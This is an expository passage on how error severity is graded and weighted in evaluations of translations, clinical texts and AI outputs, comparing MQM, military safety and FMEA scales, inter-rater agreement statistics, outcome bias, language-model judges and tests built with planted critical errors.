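These definitions combine several meanings of severity. A major error can be one that changes the meaning or one that appears in a prominent place. That suits a publisher, who wants to avoid both a wrong instruction inside a manual and a misprint on its cover. But a count of major errors alone doesn't show how many of them are dangerous.

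The version of MQM that machine translation researchers know best has no critical grade. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted MQM to rate news translations, and the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) uses a version of their scheme. They dropped the critical grade because its meaning depends on how people will use the text. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The 5 is therefore a setting for ranking translation systems, not an estimate of how much more damage a major error does than a minor one.

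For news this is a reasonable choice, since raters can hardly know what a reader will do after reading an article. It goes wrong when someone applies the same weights to a text whose instructions people follow. Suppose two systems translate a methotrexate leaflet. The first makes one mistake, "daily" for "weekly". The second gets the frequency right but has six awkward phrases, each in its own sentence. With the WMT weights, the first leaflet gets 5 penalty points and the second gets 6, so the dangerous leaflet ranks higher. With the default weights, "daily" is a critical error worth 25 penalty points, and the safe leaflet ranks higher.

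Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, describes another difference between the two versions. In the default version, one critical error brings the penalty to 25 points. WMT caps the penalty for a sentence at 25 points, and reaching that cap takes either five major errors or a sentence so garbled that raters can't pick out individual mistakes.

An error's grade has to depend on context, even for punctuation. Freitag and colleagues give a minor punctuation error a weight of 0.1, but they count omitting the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" as a major error, which carries 50 times the weight. Transius, a translation research center at the University of Geneva, likewise allows the same type of punctuation error to be rated critical in a sensitive passage and insignificant elsewhere.

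Organizations disagree widely about the ratios. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, and defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use or reuse. The table divides each set of weights by the weight of a minor error.

| Scale | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, older recommendation | 1 | 10 | 100 |
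| MQM, current default | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| MQM, WMT version | 1 | 5 | No such grade |
| European Parliament | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Tumor-board scale | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under the tumor-board weights, four clumsy phrases count for more than one recommendation of the wrong drug. Pakull and colleagues used these weights for statistical comparisons and also applied the rule that a critical error invalidates the report. Without that rule, their weighted score would not be much better than a plain error count for identifying dangerous reports.

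Even a weight of 25 may not be enough to fail a dangerous text. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of technical help written by users for other users might accept 28 penalty points per 1,000 words. A 1,000-word text whose only error is critical would score 25 and pass. Many translation buyers therefore fail any text with a critical error, whatever its total.

### Likelihood and detection

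MQM and the tumor-board scale don't record the likelihood that an error causes harm separately from its severity. A grader who thinks most patients would question a daily dose of methotrexate might lower the error's grade to major, and nobody who later saw only the grade would know why.

The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, applies to weapons, vehicles, software and other military systems. It defines severity as the size of a mishap's potential consequences and has four severity categories, with the worst effect determining which one applies.

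| Severity | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible damage | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in the hospital | Significant but reversible damage | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one day of work | Moderate, reversible damage | $100,000 to $1 million |
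| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal damage | Less than $100,000 |

"Critical" is the second-worst grade on this scale but the worst in MQM, which matters when combining data from several scales. The top category here has no upper limit, so it includes both a $10 million loss and the $125 million loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, and both one death and a hundred.

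Probability has its own scale, from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. A grid then gives the level of risk for each combination of severity and probability.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
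| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Writing "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate is a catastrophic error because it could kill the patient. Whether the risk is high, serious or medium depends on how often the error leads to a death, so a pharmacist's check can lower the rating. A sixth level of probability, "eliminated", is only for hazards that no longer exist. Under the standard, training and warnings cannot bring a hazard to that level, so the methotrexate error would stay on the list even with a warning on the box.

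*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) adds a third rating, for detection. Engineers and hospitals use it to find weak points in a process before anything goes wrong, and NASA (2024) has a handbook for a variant of it at the Goddard Space Flight Center. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, which examines the method in health care, describes the usual steps. People from several professions draw the process as a flowchart, list the ways each part can fail, and rate each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. They then multiply the ratings:

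risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

In O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, a higher detection rating means a failure is harder to detect, from 1 for a failure that people always detect to 10 for one they never detect.

Each team chooses what its severity scores mean, so two teams' results are rarely comparable. O'Reilly's template describes a 5 as only "moderately" severe. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of dispensing at a Sri Lankan hospital, uses a Canadian scale on which a 3 can mean a hospital stay.

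### Why multiplying ranks goes wrong

Suppose a team rates two errors that a model makes in letters to patients. Writing "daily" instead of "weekly" gets 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. A wrong appointment time gets 4, 5 and 5. Multiplying the three ratings gives 100 for each error, so the team would give a possible death and a wasted trip the same priority.

The ratings only put things in order, so a severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could just as well have numbered the severity levels 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 without changing their order. The same two errors would then no longer tie, because the overdose would score 100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 and the appointment 16 × 5 × 5 = 400.

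An occurrence rank of 2 could stand for an error rate of one letter in 10,000 or one in 10 million, and the difference can change which error is the bigger problem. Suppose an uncaught overdose error costs $5 million on average, an uncaught wrong appointment time costs $200, and readers miss half of each. If the appointment error occurs in one letter out of 100, its expected loss is $1 per letter. The overdose error's expected loss is $250 per letter if it occurs in one letter out of 10,000, but only 25 cents if it occurs in one out of 10 million.

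Ties are common as well. Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products. Twelve combinations make 100, including 1 × 10 × 10, which describes a harmless error that always occurs and that nobody detects.

Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA* reports that the joint handbook of the American and German car industry groups replaced the product of the ratings with tables of "action priority" in 2019, because the product had mathematical problems. People decide in advance what priority each combination of ratings gets, so they can put every failure that could cause a death near the top.

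The military grid works in a similar way and also produces ties, rating both an improbable catastrophe and a frequent but negligible mishap "medium". Somebody chose to treat those two alike, and anyone who disagrees can find the cell and object to it, whereas the ties that come from multiplying scores are accidents of how the scales were numbered.

Estimated costs avoid the problem, because multiplying a probability by a cost is legitimate, but the estimates may be poor. A team that can't say whether an overdose error occurs in one letter in 10,000 or one in 10 million doesn't know which error matters more, and using a grid would only hide this. But a team that knows the rate can often manage with a rough cost, as in the earlier break-even example.

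### The five scales side by side

The last column lists the grades for writing "methotrexate 10 mg daily" for a patient who should take it weekly. The hypothetical team assigned the FMEA ratings.

| Scale | Harm | Likelihood of harm | Detectability | Levels | Who sets them | "Daily" for "weekly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP | Actual | Not graded, since the outcome is known | Mixed in, since an error caught in time is a B | 9 | A national council | B to I, depending on what happened |
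| MQM | Potential | Mixed in, as "risk" | Not graded separately | 4 by default | Each user, starting from the defaults | Critical (25), or major (5) in the WMT version |
| MIL-STD-882E | Potential | Separate | Counts toward likelihood | 4, plus 6 for probability | The department, which must approve changes | Catastrophic, with medium to high risk |
| FMEA | Potential | Separate rating for occurrence, then multiplied | Separate, then multiplied | Usually 10 per rating | The team | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 |
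| Tumor-board scale | Potential | Mixed in, since "major" means that harm is unlikely | Not graded | 3 | The researchers | Critical, so the text is invalid |

All the scales for potential harm except the WMT version give the overdose error their top grade, but the effect of that grade differs. It invalidates a tumor-board report, while in FMEA the overdose can still rank the same as a wrong appointment time.

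### Adapting a scale

Someone who tests a model before release should grade potential harm, because nobody has acted on the outputs yet. Graders need to know what to assume, and the simplest assumption is that a reader in the intended setting follows the text as written and doesn't notice the error. The chance that the reader does notice can then go in a separate column. For each kind of error, the expected loss per output is

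P(error) × P(nobody catches it) × P(harm follows) × cost of the harm

If an error occurs in 2 of every 1,000 outputs, readers miss half of these errors, a tenth of the missed errors do harm, and each harmful error costs $1 million, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100 per output. If a new check reduces the share that readers miss from 50% to 5%, the loss falls to $10, and the evaluator has to change only one number. If a single grade combined all these factors, someone would have to regrade the errors.

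The severity grade should also not depend on how often the error occurs. The evaluator already measures frequency by counting errors in the test, so a grader who lowers an error's severity because it is rare counts its rarity twice.

It makes sense for a scale to have one level for each different response people would have to an error. A clinic that uses a model to draft letters might leave some errors alone, correct others before sending the letter, and throw out the draft for the rest, so it would need three levels. A fourth would be worth adding if some errors were bad enough for the clinic to stop using the model.

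The definitions have to fit the field. The Department of Defense's categories would be little help with a proof, since a wrong sign in pure mathematics doesn't normally injure anyone. A scale for proofs could call an error minor if readers can correct it in passing, major if the proof needs a patch but the theorem still stands, and critical if the theorem is left without a proof. OpenAI's corrections in October 2026 roughly followed this scheme. The scale measures how much repair an error needs, which is a good stand-in for its consequences in mathematics because other papers depend on whether the theorem stands. It would be a bad stand-in for prescriptions, where the most dangerous error may take one word to fix.

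The weights need the same care as the definitions, because a borrowed weight reflects the purpose it was originally chosen for. The Department of Defense's dollar thresholds rise tenfold from one category to the next, which is much steeper than 1, 5, 25 and happens to match MQM's older recommendation of 1, 10, 100. An evaluator with no basis for any of these ratios can report unweighted error counts for each grade, or use a gate for the top grade.

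The Department of Defense allows a program to tailor its categories, but the program must derive them from the standard ones, get formal approval, and document any numbers it uses for probability. A lighter version of this rule would do for a test of language models. The testers would write down the definitions and weights before anyone knows which model they favor, and get people who would act on the text to agree to them. It also helps to try the scale on a few errors whose consequences are already clear, such as "daily" for "weekly" in a dosing instruction, a dropped "not", an invented reference, and a misspelled street name. If the overdose and the street name get the same grade, or grades only a few points apart, the scale needs changing before it is used in the test.

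## Who assigns the grades and how far they agree

Under the default MQM weights, a critical error counts 25 times as much as a minor one, so a system's score can depend heavily on who grades it.

### Measuring agreement

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, a clinician and a pair of language models separately graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral.

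| | Clinician: critical | Clinician: supporting | Clinician: peripheral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models: critical | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Models: supporting | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Models: peripheral | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 5 | 20 |

They gave 14 of the 20 facts the same grade, an agreement of 70%, but some of those matches would happen by luck. If both had handed out their grades at random in the same proportions, both would have said "critical" for 7/20 × 4/20 = 7% of the facts. Adding the matches on the other two grades brings chance agreement to 34%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders covered:

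kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.55

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "critical" and "supporting" the same as one between "critical" and "peripheral". *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. With half credit for neighboring grades, observed agreement rises to 85% and chance agreement to 59.5%, so weighted kappa is 0.63. Another common version penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades, which gives 0.73 here.

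The *intraclass correlation* treats the grades as numbers, such as 2, 1 and 0, and asks how much of their variation comes from the facts themselves:

ICC = variance between facts / (variance between facts + variance between graders + leftover variance)

In the example, the variance between facts is about 0.42, the graders' averages hardly differ, and the remaining variance is 0.15. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.42/(0.42 + 0.15), or 0.74. The same 20 pairs of grades give agreement figures from 0.55 to 0.74 depending on the statistic, so a figure means little unless its author names the statistic used.

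The models called seven facts critical, and the clinician agreed on only three of them, a disagreement that none of the numbers above reveals. Twenty facts and one clinician are weak evidence about the models, but for anyone planning a gate, that row of the table is worth checking before kappa.

Raw agreement can also be high simply because most ratings fall in one category. Suppose two graders each call 5 of 100 errors critical, but never the same ones. They agree on 90 errors, but their kappa is −0.05. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests AI-written case reports, a model judge and clinicians agreed on all 30 pass-or-fail ratings for hallucination. All the ratings fell in one category, so kappa is undefined, and the test couldn't show whether the judge can tell a pass from a fail.

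### How far people agree

Professional translators agree only loosely in their MQM ratings. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports kappas of 0.21 and 0.23 for segments (sentences or short passages) in two years of English–German ratings from WMT. The study's own raters reached 0.26 to 0.54, depending on the language pair.

Much of this disagreement is about whether there is an error at all. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, asked experienced MQM raters to mark the same translations again after two months. The raters marked an overlapping error only 29% of the time, and an overlapping error with the same severity 17% of the time. So when they marked the same spot again, they gave it the same grade about 58% of the time, compared with the 56% expected from random grading if about two-thirds of errors are minor, as they were here. Raters noticed serious errors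 more consistently. They marked something again in 82% of the segments with a major error, compared with 66% for minor ones.

Clinicians do better, but their agreement varies. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, two physicians independently graded the potential harm of 138 intercepted prescriptions. Their kappa was 0.75 in hematology, 0.51 in oncology and 0.42 in pneumology. In a Chinese study, *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, pharmacists also reached 0.42 on severity, which requires a guess about what might have happened. They reached 0.86 on whether a drug problem had been resolved, which is a matter of record.

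Radiologists agree even less when they count errors. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the error counts of six radiologists who checked generated chest X-ray reports. Averaged over all error categories, the correlation between two radiologists' counts was about 0.35 for clinically significant errors and 0.14 for insignificant ones.

Training can raise these figures. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists practiced on the same patient records and discussed their differences before grading alone. Their kappa for severity was at least 0.76 at the start and 1.0 a year later. This shows they had learned to apply the rules the same way, which a comparison of systems requires, but the rules themselves could still be wrong.

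### Outcome bias

People judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, had 20 undergraduates rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

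Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Their ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even people who said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher after a success.

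Someone who grades a prescription error knowing that the patient died is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments, though none of them graded an error in a text. On a scale of potential harm, writing "daily" for "weekly" on a methotrexate prescription should get the same grade whether a pharmacist caught it or the patient died, but knowing the outcome may change the grade.

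Outcomes can be useful evidence of severity. A death, for example, shows that an error can kill, which matters if the graders didn't know it. Baron and Hershey told the students the odds in advance, so the outcome gave them no new information about the risk. An evaluator can do something similar by using past outcomes to write the severity scale and then hiding those outcomes from the graders.

In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists from other hospitals graded errors in prescriptions for intravenous feeding. They saw each child's age, weight and recent laboratory results, but not the outcome. They had to assume that the error reached the patient, so they could not use the two lowest NCC MERP severity categories.

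Graders also need to know who will read the text and what that person will do next. *Scoring medication errors using a new system* is a questionnaire in which graders give the possible consequences of 50 errors "for a typical patient". That phrase is too vague for methotrexate, because some cancer patients take it more often than once a week. A better instruction would be: "An adult with arthritis takes the tablets exactly as the label says until her next appointment, in four weeks."

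The action that follows an error can matter even more than who reads it. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 110 nurses graded a mislabeled specimen as moderate harm, and 103 graded it as a sentinel event, a hospital's term for its gravest incidents. A wrong label could lead to a repeated blood test or to surgery on the wrong person, so graders who aren't told which outcome to assume have to choose one.

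Stating the reader and the action should remove disputes of this kind, but not all disagreement, since the physicians who graded chemotherapy errors also judged potential harm and still differed.

### Language models as graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use model judges. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such judges agree with people. The researchers took Chinese descriptions of photographs and changed a single character in each to give the wrong gender, age, clothing color or clothing type. Twenty-five students and four models then rated each description's quality from 0 to 100.

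The table gives the results when the raters saw a correct description instead of the photo. Each figure is how many points lower an error scored than a wrong type of clothing, the error people minded least.

| Rater | Wrong gender | Wrong color | Wrong age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 33.7 | 20.9 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Doubao | 25.4 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.0 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
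| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.2 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

Every error was a one-character edit, yet the students' ratings differed by up to 34 points. The models agreed with the students on the worst and mildest errors, but three of the four ranked color and age errors in the opposite order, and all four rated a wrong color as much less serious than the students did. The models' scores still correlated with the students' scores at 0.72 to 0.78, so a judge can underrate a whole type of error even when the overall correlation is fairly high.

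These grades measure quality, not consequences. A wrong shirt color hardly matters in a holiday photo's caption but could ruin the description of a missing person. The models are also old, though researchers have tested newer ones in medicine, using grades that come closer to measuring consequences.

The main such test uses the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from chest X-ray reports. Each of its 400 pairs contains an original report and a rewritten one. Half of the rewrites contain a clinically significant error, such as an 8 cm mass instead of a 3 cm one, and the other half differ harmlessly, for example by placing a breathing tube within 0.9 cm of a landmark instead of 1 cm.

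Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, ran eight models on these pairs. They tried a single prompt that asked for errors and grades together, and a two-step version in which the model listed the differences, then graded each one. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model classified correctly.

| Model | Significant errors, one step | Harmless changes, one step | Significant errors, two steps | Harmless changes, two steps |
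|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0 | 53.5 | 96.5 | 45.0 |
| LingShu-32B | 99.5 | 64.0 | 97.5 | 5.5 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0 | 23.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5 | 8.0 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 49.0 | 9.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 |

Most of the models caught nearly every significant error but also condemned many harmless changes. The cost of this depends on how common significant errors are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewritten reports contain one. With the single prompt, GPT-5.1 would catch 49 of them but could also flag up to 546 harmless reports, so a radiologist who checked the flags would mostly be wasting time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would catch 46 and flag up to 152 harmless ones. (The true numbers of false alarms may be lower, because the scoring rule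 as written gives a judge no credit for a harmless pair in which it marks nothing at all.)

Some of the labels are also debatable. The benchmark treats a change from a "possible" infiltrate to a "likely" one as harmless, but a physician deciding on antibiotics might disagree. Debatable labels can't explain why the same model performed so differently with another prompt, though. The two-step prompt helped GPT-5.1 with harmless changes and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a test of a judge is valid only for the prompt used in that test.

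Model judges can be harsher or more lenient than clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models scored health assistants almost a point lower than clinicians did on clinical safety. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), models judged whether 50 answers were suitably uncertain, and GPT-5.5 accepted 17 that the stricter of two clinicians rejected. Requiring four judges to be unanimous roughly halved that number, but Grok alone did about as well. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which makes sense because even the direction of the bias varies.

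A cheaper approach does without a judge and searches for risky words. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored answers to 200 invented patient questions by looking for phrases such as instructions to start or stop a drug, doses, and advice to seek emergency care. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by hand:

score = sum of the weights of the phrases found / (1 + log(1 + length of the answer))

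Doshi applied this to three sizes of FLAN-T5 and to Phi-3-mini, all small and dated models, and no clinician graded the answers. The largest FLAN-T5 gave treatment instructions in 31% of its answers and the middle-sized one in 2.5%. This difference in behavior doesn't show which model is more dangerous, because "Go to the emergency room" raises the score even when it is the right advice for chest pain, and a correct dose can count as much as a wrong one.

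Dividing by length also makes a dangerous instruction score about a third less in a 200-word answer than in a 20-word answer, although a patient who follows it comes to the same harm. Doshi presents the score as a way to compare models' behavior, not as a measure of correctness. The score could also help pick out answers for a person to grade.

### Whether severity is too subjective to score

If experienced translators can hardly reproduce their own severity grades, the grades may be too unreliable to use in calculations. The usual reply is that experts agree on which errors are worse, even when they disagree on how much worse.

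Raters who differ in severity can still largely agree on how whole systems rank. Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups of MQM raters who had worked on the same translations. One group marked 0.53 errors per segment and the other 3.37, yet they put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order. Freitag and colleagues found that individual raters' average penalties for English–German ranged from 15% below the mean to 23% above it. Even so, about 950 rated segments per system gave a ranking close to the one from their full data. Chinese–English, where raters differed more, needed about 3,700 segments per system.

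The reply is weaker for single errors. The 20-fact example supports it, since no dispute there spanned more than one grade. But Sun and colleagues' students rated a wrong gender as the worst error, while an earlier study with a similar design found that a wrong color was worst. Apparently even the order of severity can change with the raters and the setup.

Averaging explains why systems are easier to rank than errors. If one grader's intraclass correlation is r, the average of k graders has a reliability of

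k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader's reliability (r) is 0.5, four graders together reach 0.8. The formula also fits Wang's human raters, whose reliability rose from 0.66 for one rater to 0.85 for a group of three. But it holds only if the graders' mistakes are independent. If they all underrate the severity of wrong doses, adding more graders makes the grades more consistent but doesn't correct them.

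Severity grades are therefore good enough to compare systems that make many errors, provided the same graders assess all of them. A pass/fail gate needs more reliable grades, because a single grade can fail an output without being averaged with others. Even when graders agree on which errors are worse, their agreement doesn't justify any particular numerical weight for each grade.

### A grading procedure

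An evaluator can deal with most of these problems in four steps.

1. Write anchor examples. For each grade, collect a few errors with the reason for the grade, and include close calls on both sides of the critical line. State the reader and the next action. Then have the graders practice on the same errors and discuss their differences until their agreement is acceptable. The pharmacists' 0.76 is a reasonable target.

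2. Have two people grade each error without seeing each other's grades, the name of the system or the outcome. Seeing an earlier grade is risky, as Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, found when they planted false major errors among real ones. Professional translators who reviewed the list left 13% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one translator left 79%. A second look is still useful for finding errors, since translators who reviewed their own work added 30% to 41% as many errors as they had first marked. It makes sense to settle the list of errors together and then grade them separately.

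3. Send disputes to a third grader. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, two pharmacists first discussed their differences and consulted a third if they couldn't agree. Averaging is a poor substitute. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* averages four judges' scores from 0 to 10 and calls an error severe from 7 upward. Scores of 10, 10, 3 and 3 would average 6.5, or "moderate", although half the judges gave the error the highest possible score. Dropping the errors that graders can't agree on is no better, because it removes the hardest cases. Keep the original grades too, since agreement has to be calculated from them.

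4. If a model judge grades the rest, have people regrade a random sample of its highest and lowest grades without seeing them. The highest grades reveal false alarms, and the lowest reveal dangerous errors that the judge missed. The second sample has to be large. If people check 300 errors that the judge called minor and find no critical one, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would be 200 critical errors among 20,000. Repeat the check whenever the model or the prompt changes.

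## Building tests that contain small, critical errors

Evaluators need examples of dangerous errors to test a grading procedure, but these are rare in ordinary output. If a model writes "daily" instead of "weekly" in one of every 10,000 letters, collecting 100 such mistakes would take about a million letters, and someone would have to find them without relying on the checker being tested. Inserting errors deliberately is much quicker, and the evaluator knows where each one is.

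To build a test, an evaluator takes a correct text and changes only one critical detail. The evaluator then uses both versions to test whether an automatic metric, a model judge or a person can detect the difference. A small test based on one line of a methotrexate label might have four versions of that line.

| Version | Text | A good checker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Take 10 mg once weekly" | Passes it |
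| Critical detail changed | "Take 10 mg once daily" | Rejects it |
| Critical detail removed | "Take 10 mg" | Rejects it |
| Harmless rewording | "Take 10 mg once a week" | Passes it |

The edit has to change every mention of the detail. If a later line on the label says "every Monday", changing only "weekly" creates a contradiction that a checker could catch without knowing anything about methotrexate.

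### One false claim among twenty

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a large test of this kind, VITALERRORS. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions from six datasets, each in a paragraph. It then made two altered copies of every answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo led, the falsified copy replaces "Apache" with "Sioux".

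They scored all three versions with FActScore, a standard measure of factuality. It splits an answer into small claims, checks each claim against a reference text, and gives the percentage that the reference supports. The table also includes two of the VITAL metrics that Wanner and colleagues propose instead. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Type of question | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
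|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Open-ended | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| FActScore | Single answer | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims supported | Open-ended | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Vital claims supported | Single answer | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Responses with any vital claim wrong | Open-ended | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Responses with any vital claim wrong | Single answer | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

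Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by only 5 to 6 points, about 6% to 7% of its value. A model that answered every question wrong would therefore score only slightly below one that usually answered correctly, if the rest of its text was equally good.

The drop is small because the score is an average over many claims. A response to a single-answer question contained about 22 claims, so one more false claim lowers the score by 1/22, or about 4.5 points. The drop would be smaller in a longer response. Removing the key fact did not lower the score at all, because FActScore checks only what the response states.

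The VITAL metrics score a response only on the claims that matter most to the question. To select them, GPT-4o labels each claim as vital, okay or less important, without considering whether it is true. A response to a single-answer question has four or five vital claims, so one false vital claim lowers the score by more than 20 points. The observed drop was about that large. A stricter version flags any response with at least one false vital claim.

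The gate flagged 89.5% of the falsified responses to single-answer questions, but it also flagged 45% of the unaltered ones. If 10 responses out of 1,000 had a falsified key fact, it would flag about 9 of them along with about 446 others. Nobody had checked GPT-4o's original responses, so some of those 446 would presumably contain errors of their own and be rightly flagged. Because the test planted errors in unchecked texts, nobody can tell how many.

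Omissions were harder to catch. To detect them, GPT-4o used reference documents to list the facts that a good response should contain. Removing the key fact from responses to single-answer questions lowered the share of vital facts present from 52% to 27%. But a check that flagged any response lacking a vital fact was of little use, because it flagged 54% of the unaltered responses and 68% of those with the key fact removed. On open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, it flagged 87% and 91%, respectively. People don't agree on what a biography has to include, so almost every biography lacks something on the list.

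The results probably make the VITAL metrics look somewhat better than they are, because GPT-4o wrote the responses, chose which fact to falsify, labeled the claims and checked them. The fact it selects as most important when falsifying a response is likely to be one it later labels vital. Some edits were also incomplete. In the falsified answer about Geronimo, for example, he still belongs to a band of the Chiricahua Apache.

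VITAL also grades how important a detail is to the question, rather than how serious the consequences of an error in it would be. In the earlier example of a patient who asks how long methotrexate takes to work, "take 10 mg daily" is a side remark, so the metrics would probably ignore it. Testing for dangerous errors requires changing critical details, whether or not the question is about them.

### Why a test needs harmless changes

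A checker that rejects everything will catch every planted error, so a test also needs harmless changes that look like errors, which such a checker would wrongly reject. Air traffic control provides a good example.

When a controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens to this *readback* for mistakes. For *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 pairs of instructions and readbacks, 100 of each of ten types. A model has to decide whether each readback is correct and how risky any error is. In the examples, "FL250" means flight level 250, or roughly 25,000 feet.

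| Type of readback | Example | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Climb FL250" for "climb FL250" | Correct |
| Filler words added | "Uh, climb FL250" | Correct |
| Number in another format | "Flight level two five zero" for "FL250" | Correct |
| Less critical value wrong | Radio frequency 118.1 for 118.7 | High |
| Less critical value omitted | A speed restriction left out | High |
| Condition omitted | "Climb FL250" for "climb FL250 before ALPHA" | High |
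| Critical value wrong | "Climb FL350" for "climb FL250" | Critical |
| Critical value omitted | "Heading 270" for "climb FL250 heading 270" | Critical |
| Wrong aircraft | Call sign BAW132 for BAW123 | Critical |
| Several critical errors | Wrong runway and wrong altitude | Extreme |

The three harmless types make up 300 of the 1,000 cases. Two of them change the wording, sometimes more than a dangerous readback does. "Flight level two five zero" means the same as "FL250" but shares almost no characters with it, while the dangerous readback "FL350" differs from "FL250" by one digit. A model that judges by edit size would get both wrong.

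The *dangerous downgrade rate* is the share of all cases in which a model assigns a lower risk level than the correct one:

dangerous downgrade rate = cases rated too low / all cases

Nobody can rate the 300 correct readbacks too low, so the rate can't exceed 0.7 on this test. The last column of the next table divides by the 700 dangerous readbacks instead, which is easier to interpret. None of the models was trained on the task, and their prompts contained no examples. The bottom row shows a hypothetical program that labels every readback an extreme error.

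| Model | Right about whether the readback is correct | Right risk level | Dangerous downgrade rate | Dangerous readbacks rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 79.4% | 48.5% | 0.459 | 66% |
| qwen3-4b | 71.4% | 33.0% | 0.240 | 34% |
| qwen3-8b | 72.0% | 38.2% | 0.157 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.100 | 14% |
| qwen-plus | 77.8% | 53.0% | 0.049 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 24.4% | 0.031 | 4% |
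| Always "extreme" | 70.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 0% |

The program in the bottom row is useless, yet it has a perfect downgrade rate and is right about 70% of the readbacks. Llama-3.1-8B performs similarly, with the lowest downgrade rate of the real models but the worst record on risk levels. A downgrade rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the model overrates the risk. Up to 42% of qwen-plus's ratings were too high, compared with at most 6% of gpt-4o-mini's.

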